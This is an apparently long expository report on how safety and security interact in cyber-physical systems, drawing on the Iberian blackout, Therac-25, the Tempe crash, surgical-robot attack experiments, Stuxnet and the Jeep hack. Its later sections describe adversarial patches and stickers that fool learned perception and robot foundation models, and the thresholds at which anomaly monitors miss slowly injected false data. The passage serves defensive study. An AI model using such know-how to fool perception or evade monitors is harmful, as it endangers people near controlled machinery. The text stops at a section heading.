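At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Wang, Montanari and Motter count more than 50 million people affected and at least eight deaths from disrupted medical care. A 49-member panel investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. In ENTSO-E's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel described it as the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

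Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it, including lightly loaded transmission lines, raises the voltage.

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid oscillated twice. Operators cut exports to France and, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), switched in 11 lines. This damped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose. From 12:32, large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Under Spanish rules, these plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage, so they now absorbed less reactive power. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate the reduction at about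 100 MVAr in *The Iberian Blackout*.

At 12:32:57, a protective relay near Granada disconnected a transformer because of high voltage. The grid lost 355 MW of generation and 165 MVAr of reactive power absorption, so the voltage rose further. Plants near Badajoz with an output of 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, and another 928 MW followed almost immediately. The relays were there to protect equipment from high voltage, but each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that remained. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France had also disconnected.

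Operators had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but they had to switch it on by hand. As Albustami and Taha note, the panel found manual control too slow for the final 38 seconds. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was meant for a shortage of power, and disconnecting customers when the voltage is too high tends to raise it further.

The blackout therefore only partly fits Leveson's account, because some equipment did not meet its requirements. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, several conventional power stations provided less voltage control than they should have, and some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated. The rules themselves left almost no margin, because Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its main network in some conditions, while certain plants had to stay connected only up to that voltage.

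The role of inertia is in dispute. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain synchronised with the rest of Europe. Wang, Montanari and Motter argue that the frequency disturbance deserves more attention. In their simulations, quadrupling the inertia slowed the disturbance's spread to 36% of its original speed. A slower spread would have given operators more time, but the simulations don't show that they could have stopped the collapse. There was no sign of sabotage. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack (Insurance Journal, 2025), and the panel's final list of causes does not include one.

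### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three. Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. The strong beam was dangerous if it fired without the target in place. Independent hardware interlocks prevented this on an earlier model, the Therac-20, but the manufacturer, AECL, left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

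In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to "e" for electrons within a few seconds. The software was still setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and did not register the change properly. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rad instead of 180. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54", and the operator, who was used to harmless error messages, pressed the key to continue.

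The Therac-20 had the same programming error, but on that machine it only blew fuses. AECL's safety analysis had left out programming errors, yet it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different error, in which a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software then skipped a safety check. Correcting the Tyler error would not have prevented the Yakima overdose, but an interlock that physically blocked the strong beam could have stopped both. AECL eventually added hardware protection.

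### Fourteen years of surgical robot reports

Broken parts are much more prominent in robotic surgery records. A 2016 study by Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues examined 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the FDA received between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient in 14.7% of the reports, and 10.5% described electrical arcing. Unintended operation of an instrument, the category closest to an unsafe control action, accounted for 8.6%. Surgical teams interrupted about one in ten of the reported procedures, usually to finish without the robot.

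These numbers don't measure how dangerous the robots were. Hospitals and manufacturers do not report every incident, and some reports are incomplete. A report of a death does not establish that the robot caused it, because patients also die in operations where the equipment works properly. The researchers estimated a fairly steady rate of about 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 procedures from 2007 onwards, but that rate depends on how many incidents people reported.

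The reports may also understate problems with software and timing, because a slightly late movement may look like the surgeon's mistake, whereas anyone in the operating theatre can see a broken instrument tip.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A Volvo with Uber's automated driving system was travelling at about 71 km/h with a safety driver at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

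| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Recognised a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second wait |
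| 0.2 | Ended the wait, sounded an alarm and began to slow the car |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as stationary or as moving along the road, when she was walking across it. Uber had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

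Uber's engineers had added the one-second wait so that false alarms would not cause sudden braking. The car travelled about 19 m during that second. Braking at 7 m/s², the most that Uber's system allowed, it would have needed roughly 28 m to stop. The car was about 110 m away when its radar first detected the pedestrian.

Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and its braking system avoided a collision in 17 of them. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

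### What learned perception adds

In Tyler, Tempe and Spain, a controller acted without accurate information about the process it controlled. The Therac-25 software did not register the operator's correction, the Uber software lost track of a pedestrian's movement, and the Spanish solar plants adjusted their reactive power without regard to the voltage. Each system also lacked a safeguard or margin that could have contained the error. AECL had removed its interlocks, Uber had switched off Volvo's braking, and Spain had allowed voltages almost up to the level at which plants disconnect. The surgical reports fit this pattern less well because many of them describe parts that broke.

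Once investigators knew how the Therac-25 had failed, they could correct the programming error. A learned model can misclassify a pedestrian as a vehicle even when the camera, the computer and the code are all working correctly. Engineers may have no faulty line of code to repair, and they may be unable to test the model against a written specification because none describes what a pedestrian looks like in every image. They can retrain the model on more examples, but this may change how it classifies other images.

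These errors are also hard to detect while the machine is running. A broken sensor often gives no reading or an impossible one, which a simple check can catch, but a mistaken label such as "vehicle" looks like normal output. Feng and colleagues note that a chance reflection can cause the same misperception as an attacker's laser. Other software then acts on the error, as in 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after misjudging the kind of collision it had been in.

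In Tempe, the car's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, which was a warning sign. The first change came 5.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 100 m from the point of collision. Uber could have programmed the car to slow down whenever the classification changed, though this would have caused some unnecessary braking.

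## How safety and security relate

A chance reflection and an attacker's laser can both confuse a car's camera and cause the same injury to a pedestrian. Traditionally, though, a safety team has dealt with the reflection and a security team with the laser, each using its own standards, methods and vocabulary.

### Intent and direction of harm

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whatever the cause, and security is protection of a system against deliberate interference. By these definitions, a deliberate attack that could hurt people is a matter of both safety and security. Many engineers use "safety" more narrowly, for accidental harm alone, and usage differs between industries. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared how the power grid, nuclear power and telecommunications sectors define the two words, and found inconsistencies and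 overlaps. SEMA stands for the two distinctions they used to sort the definitions: system or environment, and malicious or accidental.

| | Accidental | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| The system harms its surroundings | A worn cable lets a surgical instrument slip into an artery | Someone steers a hijacked car into a crowd |
| The surroundings harm the system | Lightning damages a substation | An intruder wipes the computers in a grid control centre |

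In the narrow sense, safety concerns accidental harm from a system to its surroundings, and security concerns malicious harm from the surroundings to the system. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) draw the same contrast in direction in *Security-Informed Safety*. The lightning strike and the hijacked car fit neither description. In the hijacking, a forged command enters the car's system and makes the car collide with something. Harm can pass through a system in this way only when a computer controls something physical.

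*Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security* (Karanikas, 2018) argues that whether a threat comes from inside or outside a system is an unreliable guide to whether it is a safety or a security problem. Attackers can work inside the system, and the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 started with a natural disaster outside the plant. Karanikas also rejects the test of whether someone acted deliberately, because people often do things on purpose that later prove wrong. A better test is whether they wanted the outcome. Uber's engineers deliberately switched off Volvo's emergency braking before the Tempe crash, but nobody wanted a crash, so it was a safety problem. Institutions don't always apply this test. Investigators treated the 2015 Germanwings crash as a safety event, even though the co-pilot crashed the airliner deliberately.

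German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, as Spanish does with *seguridad*. Chinese engineers use *anquan* for both, which Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), considers a practical problem. Suppose a carmaker argues that it has dealt with every hazard it identified, but an attacker could get past the signature check on software updates and change how the car detects objects. Reviewers who read only about an "*anquan* problem" may ask whether the list of hazards was complete and never ask who could tamper with an update. Zhao proposes a separate word for security, *anbao*, and argues that engineers must distinguish the two concepts before they can study how one affects the other.

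### The argument for judging them together

The case for joint treatment has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A cyber-physical system does physical harm through its actuators.
2. An actuator carries out a command whatever its origin.
3. Engineers who argue that a system is safe assume that its data are genuine and that its safeguards fail independently.
4. An attacker can make both assumptions false.
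5. A safety argument that ignores security is therefore incomplete.

The first premise has to include actuators that fail to act when they should, such as brakes that stay off. The second premise is true of most machines by default. For example, messages on the standard network inside most cars carry no proof of who sent them. Designers can limit what an actuator will do, as BMW does by capping steering force, and such a cap applies whether a harmful command comes from a fault or an intruder.

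Engineers trust paired sensors because they expect a broken one to give an odd reading that the other will contradict. But an attacker who controls both sensors can make them agree on a false value. Bloomfield and colleagues note that safety and security both rely on several barriers that are as independent as possible, and that security considerations are likely to call that independence into question.

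Suppose that two channels can each shut down a turbine that is spinning too fast, and that each fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands. Now suppose that technicians use the same password for both, and let q be the chance that an intruder has used it to disable them by the time the turbine overspeeds. Then

chance that both fail = q + (1 − q) p²

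where p is 1 in 10,000. If q is 1 in 1,000, the pair fails about once in 1,000 demands, which makes it ten times less reliable than either channel was supposed to be alone. A third channel with the same password would hardly help, because it would turn p² into p³ and leave q as it was. To keep the original figure, the engineers would have to show that q is far below 1 in 100 million, and nobody can show that about a password.

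Engineers already allow for accidents that disable both channels, such as a flood or the loss of a shared power supply. A flood would coincide with a turbine overspeed only by chance, but an intruder who can also reach the turbine's speed controller can disable the channels first and then make the turbine overspeed.

*Security-Informed Safety*, a paper by Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues on smart instruments in industrial plants, calls a safety demonstration without security "incomplete and unconvincing". NPSA, Britain's protective security authority, publishes a code of practice on security-informed safety for the railways. Its slogan, "if it's not secure, it's not safe", overstates the argument, because missing security evidence doesn't prove that a machine is dangerous, and a security weakness that gives an attacker no route to an actuator may not affect safety.

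Considering security can still change an engineer's work a great deal. In their 2013 paper, Bloomfield and colleagues outlined a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for a device such as an infusion pump, and then reviewed it with attackers in mind. The hazards stayed the same, but their likelihood of leading to an accident changed, and much of the case needed new material. The claim that the pump a hospital receives is equivalent to the one tested now had to cover tampering in the supply chain. The claim that the pump would remain safe in future also needed more support, because attackers improve while a pump's defences age. The maker may therefore have to plan for a shorter service life.

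### Objections

Safety engineers can use records of past failures to estimate how often a bearing will wear out. They can't estimate the likelihood of an attack in the same way, because attackers look for the weakest point and a newly published flaw can suddenly make a difficult attack easy. In *Safety Versus Security*, a paper on nuclear systems, Clements and StJohn-Green call the risk an adversary adds "uncalibrated".

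This is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for q, but leaving attacks out of the calculation amounts to setting q to zero, the least believable value. Engineers also manage without failure rates for software. In layer of protection analysis, a standard method, engineers multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each safeguard fails. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) adds attacks to this analysis.

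The calculation is more useful when engineers start from the tolerable accident rate and work out how often the safeguards may fail. If the dangerous event happens once in 10 years and an accident is tolerable once in 10,000 years, the safeguards may fail in at most 1 of 1,000 demands, including failures caused by attacks. Engineers who can't justify a lower failure rate for attacks need a safeguard that can't be reached through any network, such as a spring-loaded relief valve.

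Most recorded harm has been accidental, as in the Therac-25 overdoses, the Tempe crash and the Iberian blackout, which is a good reason to spend most of a safety budget on preventing accidents. But these records are a weaker guide to future harm, because many of these machines had no network connection until recently, and because a single attack can affect a whole fleet at once, as with the rooftop inverters. The records may also undercount attacks. The operators of a Polish plant at first mistook an attack for a contractor's error.

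Security also covers matters that have little to do with safety, such as the privacy of patients' records. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore sort issues into those that concern only security, only safety, or both, so that only the last group needs joint treatment. Sorting them takes some care because a breach that injures nobody directly, such as the theft of a circuit diagram, may help someone plan an attack that injures people.

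The strongest practical objection to merging the two disciplines is that it could weaken both. Safety engineers like to publicise a fault so that others can learn from it, whereas security engineers often keep a flaw secret until there is a fix. Glesner, Geysmans and Turcanu (2022) observe in *Two sides of the same coin* that institutions promote integration as a vision without always making clear how staff should carry it out, and that everyday practice in the two fields may diverge. A single department might also neglect whichever problem is less urgent. However, judging safety and security together doesn't require a single department. Zhao describes a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which the two teams work separately but exchange specified information at agreed points. This seems better, provided someone has the authority to decide when the teams disagree. The Safety-Critical Systems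 Club (SCSC), a professional network, produced its guidance *Security Informed Safety* (2025) because engineers had little advice on how to structure a combined argument.

### Four ways in which they interact

In a 2015 survey, Siwar Kriaa and colleagues distinguished four relations between safety and security: dependence, reinforcement, conflict and independence.

Dependence between safety and security means that one can't be achieved without the other. Railway signalling keeps trains apart only if nobody has altered the data it uses. Security can also depend on safety. After an accident, safety alarms may fill an operator's screen and hide the warning of an intrusion.

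Reinforcement means that a measure taken for safety also serves security, or the reverse. Machines commonly attach a checksum to each message to reveal random transmission errors, but an attacker who changes the message can recalculate the checksum. A message authentication code is a similar tag that depends on a secret key, so it reveals both errors and forgeries. The hardware interlock that the Therac-25 lacked would also have served both purposes, by stopping a malicious command as well as a programming error.

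The usual example of conflict between safety and security is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. Researchers also tell the story of a European luxury car that unlocked its doors when enough weight pressed on the roof, so that passengers could escape after a rollover. Thieves found they could get in by jumping on the roof.

Safety and security are independent when a measure for one has no effect on the other. A second computer running the same software protects against the first one breaking down, but it has the same security flaws. Engineers need to identify such cases so that they don't count a safety measure as a defence against attack.

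### When protection gets in the way

An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm, and doctors adjust its settings by radio. In 2008, Daniel Halperin and colleagues showed in a laboratory that an outsider with radio equipment could change a defibrillator's settings and make it deliver a shock. A password would make this harder, but if the patient collapsed in another country, the emergency staff wouldn't have the password and couldn't wait for it.

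One partial solution is to require physical closeness for access. On most models, a magnet held against the chest suspends the shocks without a password, and someone near enough to do that could hurt the patient in simpler ways. But the magnet doesn't let a doctor read the device's records or reprogram it. Tamara Denning and colleagues proposed, also in 2008, that patients wear a separate device that blocks unknown radios and that emergency staff could take off. A patient who loses the device also loses the protection. This is probably the right way for an implant's security to fail, since a patient is more likely to need care at an unfamiliar hospital than to meet an attacker with the right radio.

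Encryption conflicts with safety when it uses up time that a control loop needs, and how much this matters depends on the loop. In remote surgery, an extra millisecond for security would let an instrument moving at 50 mm/s travel another 0.05 mm, which is negligible. But in a substation, the most urgent message telling a breaker to open has about 3 ms to arrive, so a millisecond of security processing at each end would use two-thirds of that time.

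An early security standard for these messages, from 2007, called for digital signatures, which typical substation processors could not compute quickly enough. The 2020 edition uses message authentication codes, which are much faster. The relay has to verify that a message is genuine, but the message doesn't need to be secret, because anyone nearby will notice the breaker opening. The *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) from Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, similarly warns that vague requirements for a "secure channel" can lead engineers to choose algorithms that slow the system down.

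Many office computers lock an account after several wrong passwords. In a control room, the same setting could lock out an operator who mistypes a password while a power line is overloading. An attacker could also lock out the whole shift by entering wrong passwords for each operator. Designers can apply the lock only to remote logins and rely on a guarded door to keep intruders out of the control room. They can also keep the emergency stop outside the login system, or provide an emergency account that always works but sets off an alarm when used.

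The Germanwings crash shows how hard it is to write a rule that serves both safety and security. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that passengers could not break down. The crew could enter an emergency code on a keypad outside if the pilots collapsed. A pilot inside could block the code, because the designers assumed that an attacker would be outside and might force someone to reveal it. In 2015 the co-pilot waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and flew the plane into a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board.

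### Methods for joint analysis

These conflicts match entries on the checklist of unsafe control actions in STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis. A locked account blocks a command needed for safety, slow encryption delays one, and an unprotected defibrillator accepts one it should reject. STPA-Sec, which William Young and Leveson described in 2014, extends the method to security. Analysts draw the same control loops and look for the same unsafe commands, but they also ask how someone could cause each one deliberately. For example, a car may fail to brake for a pedestrian because a lens is dirty or because someone is flooding the car's network and delaying the braking command.

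STPA-Sec starts from the harm, so analysts don't have to list every flaw in every component first, but this also limits the method. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner applied it to a real automotive case in 2016 and found it most useful while the design was still a concept, and insufficient on its own for the later stages.

Other methods combine two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts with an accident and branches down into the failures that could cause it, and an attack tree does the same for an attacker's goal. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, give the example of a drone that crashes into a person. In their illustrative figures, which are unrealistically high, the chance of a damaged rotor is 0.7, of a miscalculation 0.2 and of lost messages 0.5. Any of the three can cause the crash, so if they are independent its probability is

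1 − (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.88

An attacker can also cause message loss by flooding the network. If that attack has a 0.4 chance of success, the probability of message loss rises to 0.7 and the probability of a crash to about 0.93.

*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) explains that fault trees and attack trees treat alternatives differently. If two independent faults have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, the chance of at least one is 0.58. If the same numbers are the chances of success for two alternative attacks, analysts normally use 0.4, on the assumption that the attacker will choose the one more likely to succeed. A tree that combines faults and attacks without distinguishing between them can therefore give the wrong probability.

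Kolb and colleagues compared 14 methods that use such models and concluded that the interaction between safety and security was "still ill-understood". The methods combined existing techniques but added no way to represent this interaction. A broader review of 68 methods, summarised by Kavallieratos, Katsikas and Gkioulos (2020) in *Cyberphysical Systems*, found too little work on resolving conflicts and on checking whether the methods are correct or effective.

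More recent work has made progress on the first problem. In *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, Li, Liu and Li (2025) criticize existing methods for connected cars for still only overlaying one analysis on the other. They use copulas, functions that combine the probabilities of two events with a measure of how strongly the events depend on each other. If a hardware failure and a successful attack each have a probability of 1%, the probability of both is 0.01% if they are independent, but as much as 1% if one always accompanies the other. In the model, the risk of joint failure rises with the dependence, and prompt security patches reduce it. The first result is almost true by construction, since the parameter in these functions measures dependence. The results also come from simulations, and a carmaker would still need data to estimate the dependence in its own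 vehicles.

Pekaric and colleagues built a toolchain, SAFT-GT, to reduce the work of drawing the trees. It generates them semi-automatically from a description of the system's hardware, software and data flows, and repeats the analysis while the system is running, so a drone could respond to a higher risk by flying home. SAFT-GT estimates the chance of an attack using public scores that predict whether anyone will exploit a known flaw. Analysts therefore do not have to guess an attacker's skill, but the scores describe attacks in general and give little information about who might want to attack a particular drone. Experts at a workshop considered the toolchain relevant and usable, and it ran fast enough in timing tests to be practical, but neither result shows that it finds hazards that separate teams would miss.

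Dstl tested a tool that combines security, safety and human factors, and supports STPA. A supplier spent about a week using it to write requirements for software that tracks deliveries by a military drone. These included 23 requirements for human factors and safety and 8 for security. Dstl then compared the requirements with considerations it had prepared in advance. The requirements covered 69% of the considerations for equipment and 56% of those for information, but none of those for military doctrine. Dstl thinks better access to defence experts, time management and quality checks would have raised these figures considerably.

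Some of the most useful requirements were outside the project's scope. One was that the drone should detect false GPS signals, which the tracking software team could not implement. Dstl recommends passing such requirements to whoever can act on them. The trial had one supplier and one product, so it does not show whether separate safety and security teams would have done better or worse.

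## What attacks on control loops have done

Attackers have spilled sewage, broken centrifuges and cut off electricity by interfering with control loops. In demonstrations, researchers have taken over a surgical robot and stopped a car on a motorway. The physical effects depended largely on which part of the loop they reached.

### Four places to interfere

Cardenas marks eight points where someone can attack a control loop, including the sensors, the controller, the actuators and the links between them. Most cases fall into four groups:

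| What the attacker affects | Effect on the loop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | The controller acts on a false picture of the process | Sound waves make a drone's gyroscope report movement that isn't happening |
| The controller's logic | The controller computes harmful commands | Centrifuges at an Iranian plant spin too fast and too slowly |
| Commands | The actuator does something nobody intended, or does nothing | Pumping stations in Australia spill sewage |
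| The operator's view | People see false readings, old readings or none | Polish grid operators lose contact with wind farms |

The first publicly reported attack on this kind of control system took place in Australia in 2000. A contractor who wanted a permanent job on the sewage network of Maroochy Shire, Queensland, sent the network false radio signals for three months. Untreated sewage ran into parks, rivers and hotel grounds and killed marine life.

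One attack can affect several parts of the loop. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, altered the logic of controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz so that they ran the centrifuges far outside their proper speeds until the machines broke. Stuxnet also falsified the readings displayed in the control room. According to Cardenas, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them for as long as the attack lasted.

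In December 2015, intruders used the control-room computers of Ukrainian electricity companies to open circuit breakers, and about 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. A second attack a year later used software that could compose the harmful commands itself. In 2017, investigators found malware called Triton in the safety system of a plant in the Middle East, where it had caused at least one shutdown. A safety system is meant to stop the process before an accident when everything else has failed, and an attacker who controls it can prevent it from doing so.

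### Experiments on a surgical robot

The Raven II is a two-armed surgical robot built for research. In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Bonaci, Herron and colleagues at the University of Washington placed a computer on the network between the robot and its console so that they could delay, discard or change the operator's commands. Twenty engineering students took part, though some tests had only a few participants. The students had to move three rubber blocks across a pegboard, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons.

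When the researchers randomly discarded more than half of the commands, the robot still worked, but grasping became difficult. When they discarded 90%, it was almost unusable. Irregular delays also slowed people down. One participant's time rose from 40 seconds without delay to 520 seconds with a delay that varied between 100 and 250 milliseconds, while another's rose from 33 to 87 seconds. The published times cover three people, too few to estimate how large the effect usually is.

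In one experiment, five participants operated a surgical robot while researchers altered their commands, in some cases completely reversing the arms' movements. The participants adapted within about a second and a half, and all finished the task. Random combinations of changes caused more trouble, leading participants to drop blocks or move the arms out of the permitted area. Unlike a surgeon, the participants knew that an attack might come.

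The researchers could also take control of the robot away from its operator. They could disable it, too, by using its emergency stop, which worked as designed. The robot's software halts the arms when a command would move them too fast or too far, and a single false message was enough to trigger this stop. By triggering it repeatedly, the researchers kept the robot from restarting, which would have made surgery impossible.

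Many of these attacks succeeded because the robot accepted commands without checking who had sent them. Bonaci and colleagues found that encrypting the traffic needed about 3 MB of extra memory and no noticeable extra processing, although they doubted that encrypting the video would be fast enough. A decade later, *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery*, from a 2025 consensus conference, called for end-to-end encryption of video, audio and control signals. But encryption can't stop an attacker from blocking or delaying messages.

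It also does little against an intruder inside the robot's own computer. *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) examined this case, assuming that the intruder had already got through the hospital's network. The malware changed the motor commands after the robot's safety software had approved them, and the arms jumped by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds. The feedback loop corrected small errors unless they lasted more than 64 milliseconds.

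As a defence, the researchers built a mathematical model of the arm. Before each command reached the motors, the model predicted how the arm would respond, and the detector raised an alarm if it expected a jump of more than 1 mm. Each prediction took about 0.011 milliseconds, well within the robot's one-millisecond cycle. They compared the detector with the robot's existing checks in about 3,300 runs, most of them simulated:

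| Attack | Detector | Harmful cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False inputs from the surgeon | Model of the arm | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| | Robot's own checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Altered motor commands | Model of the arm | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| | Robot's own checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |

Alemzadeh and colleagues report an average accuracy of 90%, but the false alarms matter more in practice. If the same rates applied to whole operations and one operation in 10,000 were attacked, the model would probably catch that attack, but it would also interrupt about 1,200 operations in which nothing was wrong. The model covered only three of the arm's seven joints, and the arm was not working on tissue, which would push back against the instruments.

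### Robots in clinical use

No public report appears to document an attack that took control of a surgical robot during an operation on a patient. In the known incidents, attackers got no further than the manufacturers' office systems. Intuitive (2026) announced in March that an intruder had used an employee's account to reach customer and staff data. The company said its da Vinci and Ion robots were unaffected because they run on separate networks.

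That same month, an attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping at Stryker, which makes joint implants and a robotic arm for fitting them. Bagaria, Vaishya and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is imperative in robotic arthroplasty*, report the company's assurance that the arm remained safe. It has no network connection, and staff load each surgical plan from an encrypted USB drive. Bagaria and colleagues call the risk of manipulated surgical data "largely theoretical" in robotic joint replacement, and think it extremely unlikely that an attack would directly alter an operation.

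Both assurances come from companies with an interest in giving them, but the separation they describe is a real obstacle to attackers. It is less complete for telesurgery, which needs a network. Other hospital machines are already networked, and *Protecting procedural care*, a 2022 article, mentions several security flaws in robots that deliver medical supplies.

### The Jeep demonstration

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of parts of a Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* journalist who had agreed to the test, drove it on a motorway near St. Louis. The researchers worked from a house about 16 km away and reached the car through the mobile connection of its entertainment unit. They turned on the wipers and the radio, then disabled the accelerator, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. In a car park, they disabled the brakes,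 and the Jeep slid into a ditch.

The entertainment unit had become safety-critical because attackers could reach the brakes through it. The two researchers could turn the steering wheel only in reverse and disable the brakes only at low speed, because the car's computers rejected such commands when the car was moving faster. Designers had added those restrictions for ordinary safety reasons.

Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days, and the mobile operator blocked the attack route through its network. Fiat Chrysler knew of no injuries. The recall was large because every car with the same unit had the same weakness.

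Criminals have shown less interest in attacking car brakes. The closest real case Cardenas mentions is in Austin, Texas, where someone misused a remote-disabling feature to immobilise hundreds of cars. This stranded their owners, but the cars were not travelling at speed on a motorway at the time.

### Deceiving learned models

An attacker can also change what a car's sensors receive, without tampering with its computers or needing its software to malfunction. According to Feng and colleagues, false laser pulses can impair a lidar's detection of obstacles, and false satellite signals can make a vehicle miscalculate its position.

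Learned models add another weakness, because small changes that a person would ignore can alter their output. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. An image classifier mistook it for a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the frames. But the researchers tested their own classifier, whereas a commercial car has other software around the model.

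Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested attacks on traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars in 2025. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One reason is that many systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to prevent recognition during the car's whole approach. If an attack succeeds in 95% of frames, and the frames are independent, it will succeed in 50 frames in a row only about 8% of the time. Real frames resemble each other, so the true figure would be higher. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that doesn't exist, because one false detection may be enough.

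Robot foundation models are large models, trained on many tasks, that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Taowen Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small printed patch in the camera's view could make such models fail. In some simulated tasks, the robot's success rate fell to zero. The researchers could also steer the arm in a direction they chose, which is more worrying near people than a failed task.

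Training such a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve this. Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction without harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement, and a text filter can't determine whether the movement is physically safe. They recommend also checking each planned action against physical limits, with hardware safeguards that can block it. Like BMW's cap on steering force, such limits work regardless of what caused the harmful command.

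### Checking measurements against physics

Alemzadeh's model of the arm is an example of physics-based detection, in which a monitor compares what sensors report with what should be happening. At each step the monitor calculates

r = y − ŷ

where y is the measurement and ŷ is the prediction. The difference r is called the residual, and the monitor raises an alarm when its size exceeds a threshold.

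The prediction can come from past data or from physical laws. Cardenas illustrates both with a water tank. If the level has always stayed between 1 and 2 metres, a reading of 2.5 metres is suspicious. If someone opens the intake valve and the level doesn't rise, the valve, the sensor or the controller has a problem. Monitors based on past data tend to give more false alarms, because harmless events can also be new. But they can help against a slow attack that obeys the laws of physics at every step and brings the system into a state it has never been in.

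Any detection threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, measured this trade-off for a surgical robot. They added false data to recordings of normal motion and looked for the smallest error at the instrument tip that a monitor could detect. They treated errors of up to 1 mm as acceptable.

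The monitor could distinguish a sudden jump of 0.14 mm in a joint's reported position from normal data, but an error that built up over its 0.227-second window had to reach 1.3 mm. The researchers counted an error as distinguishable if the monitor scored falsified data higher than normal data in nine out of ten comparisons. This test didn't set the threshold that a working alarm needs. A monitor that decides every 0.227 seconds makes about 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 16 false alarms in each hour of surgery.

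If the residuals followed a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations would cause about 43 false alarms an hour. Raising it to five would cut this to about one every 110 hours, but attackers could then hide larger errors. Real residuals don't follow a bell curve, because a few normal movements look very unusual. With the alarm rate fixed in advance, Zhang and colleagues found no workable threshold for any of the three patterns of false data they tried. In their abstract, they are more optimistic, emphasizing that a monitor can detect sudden jumps well below 1 mm.

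Detection also depends on which signals are compared. Comparing the arm's commanded position with its reported position revealed altered motor commands once the error reached 0.53 mm. If the attacker changed the commanded position itself, the error had to reach 2.85 mm, because the arm followed the false command and the two positions differed little. This attack would be harder to detect on a more precise robot. Both figures depend on a simulation of how the arm would have moved.

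At Natanz, a monitor in the control room would have received the same replayed readings as the operators. Cardenas therefore favours placing monitors close to the machinery as well as in the control room.

### False data that passes the check

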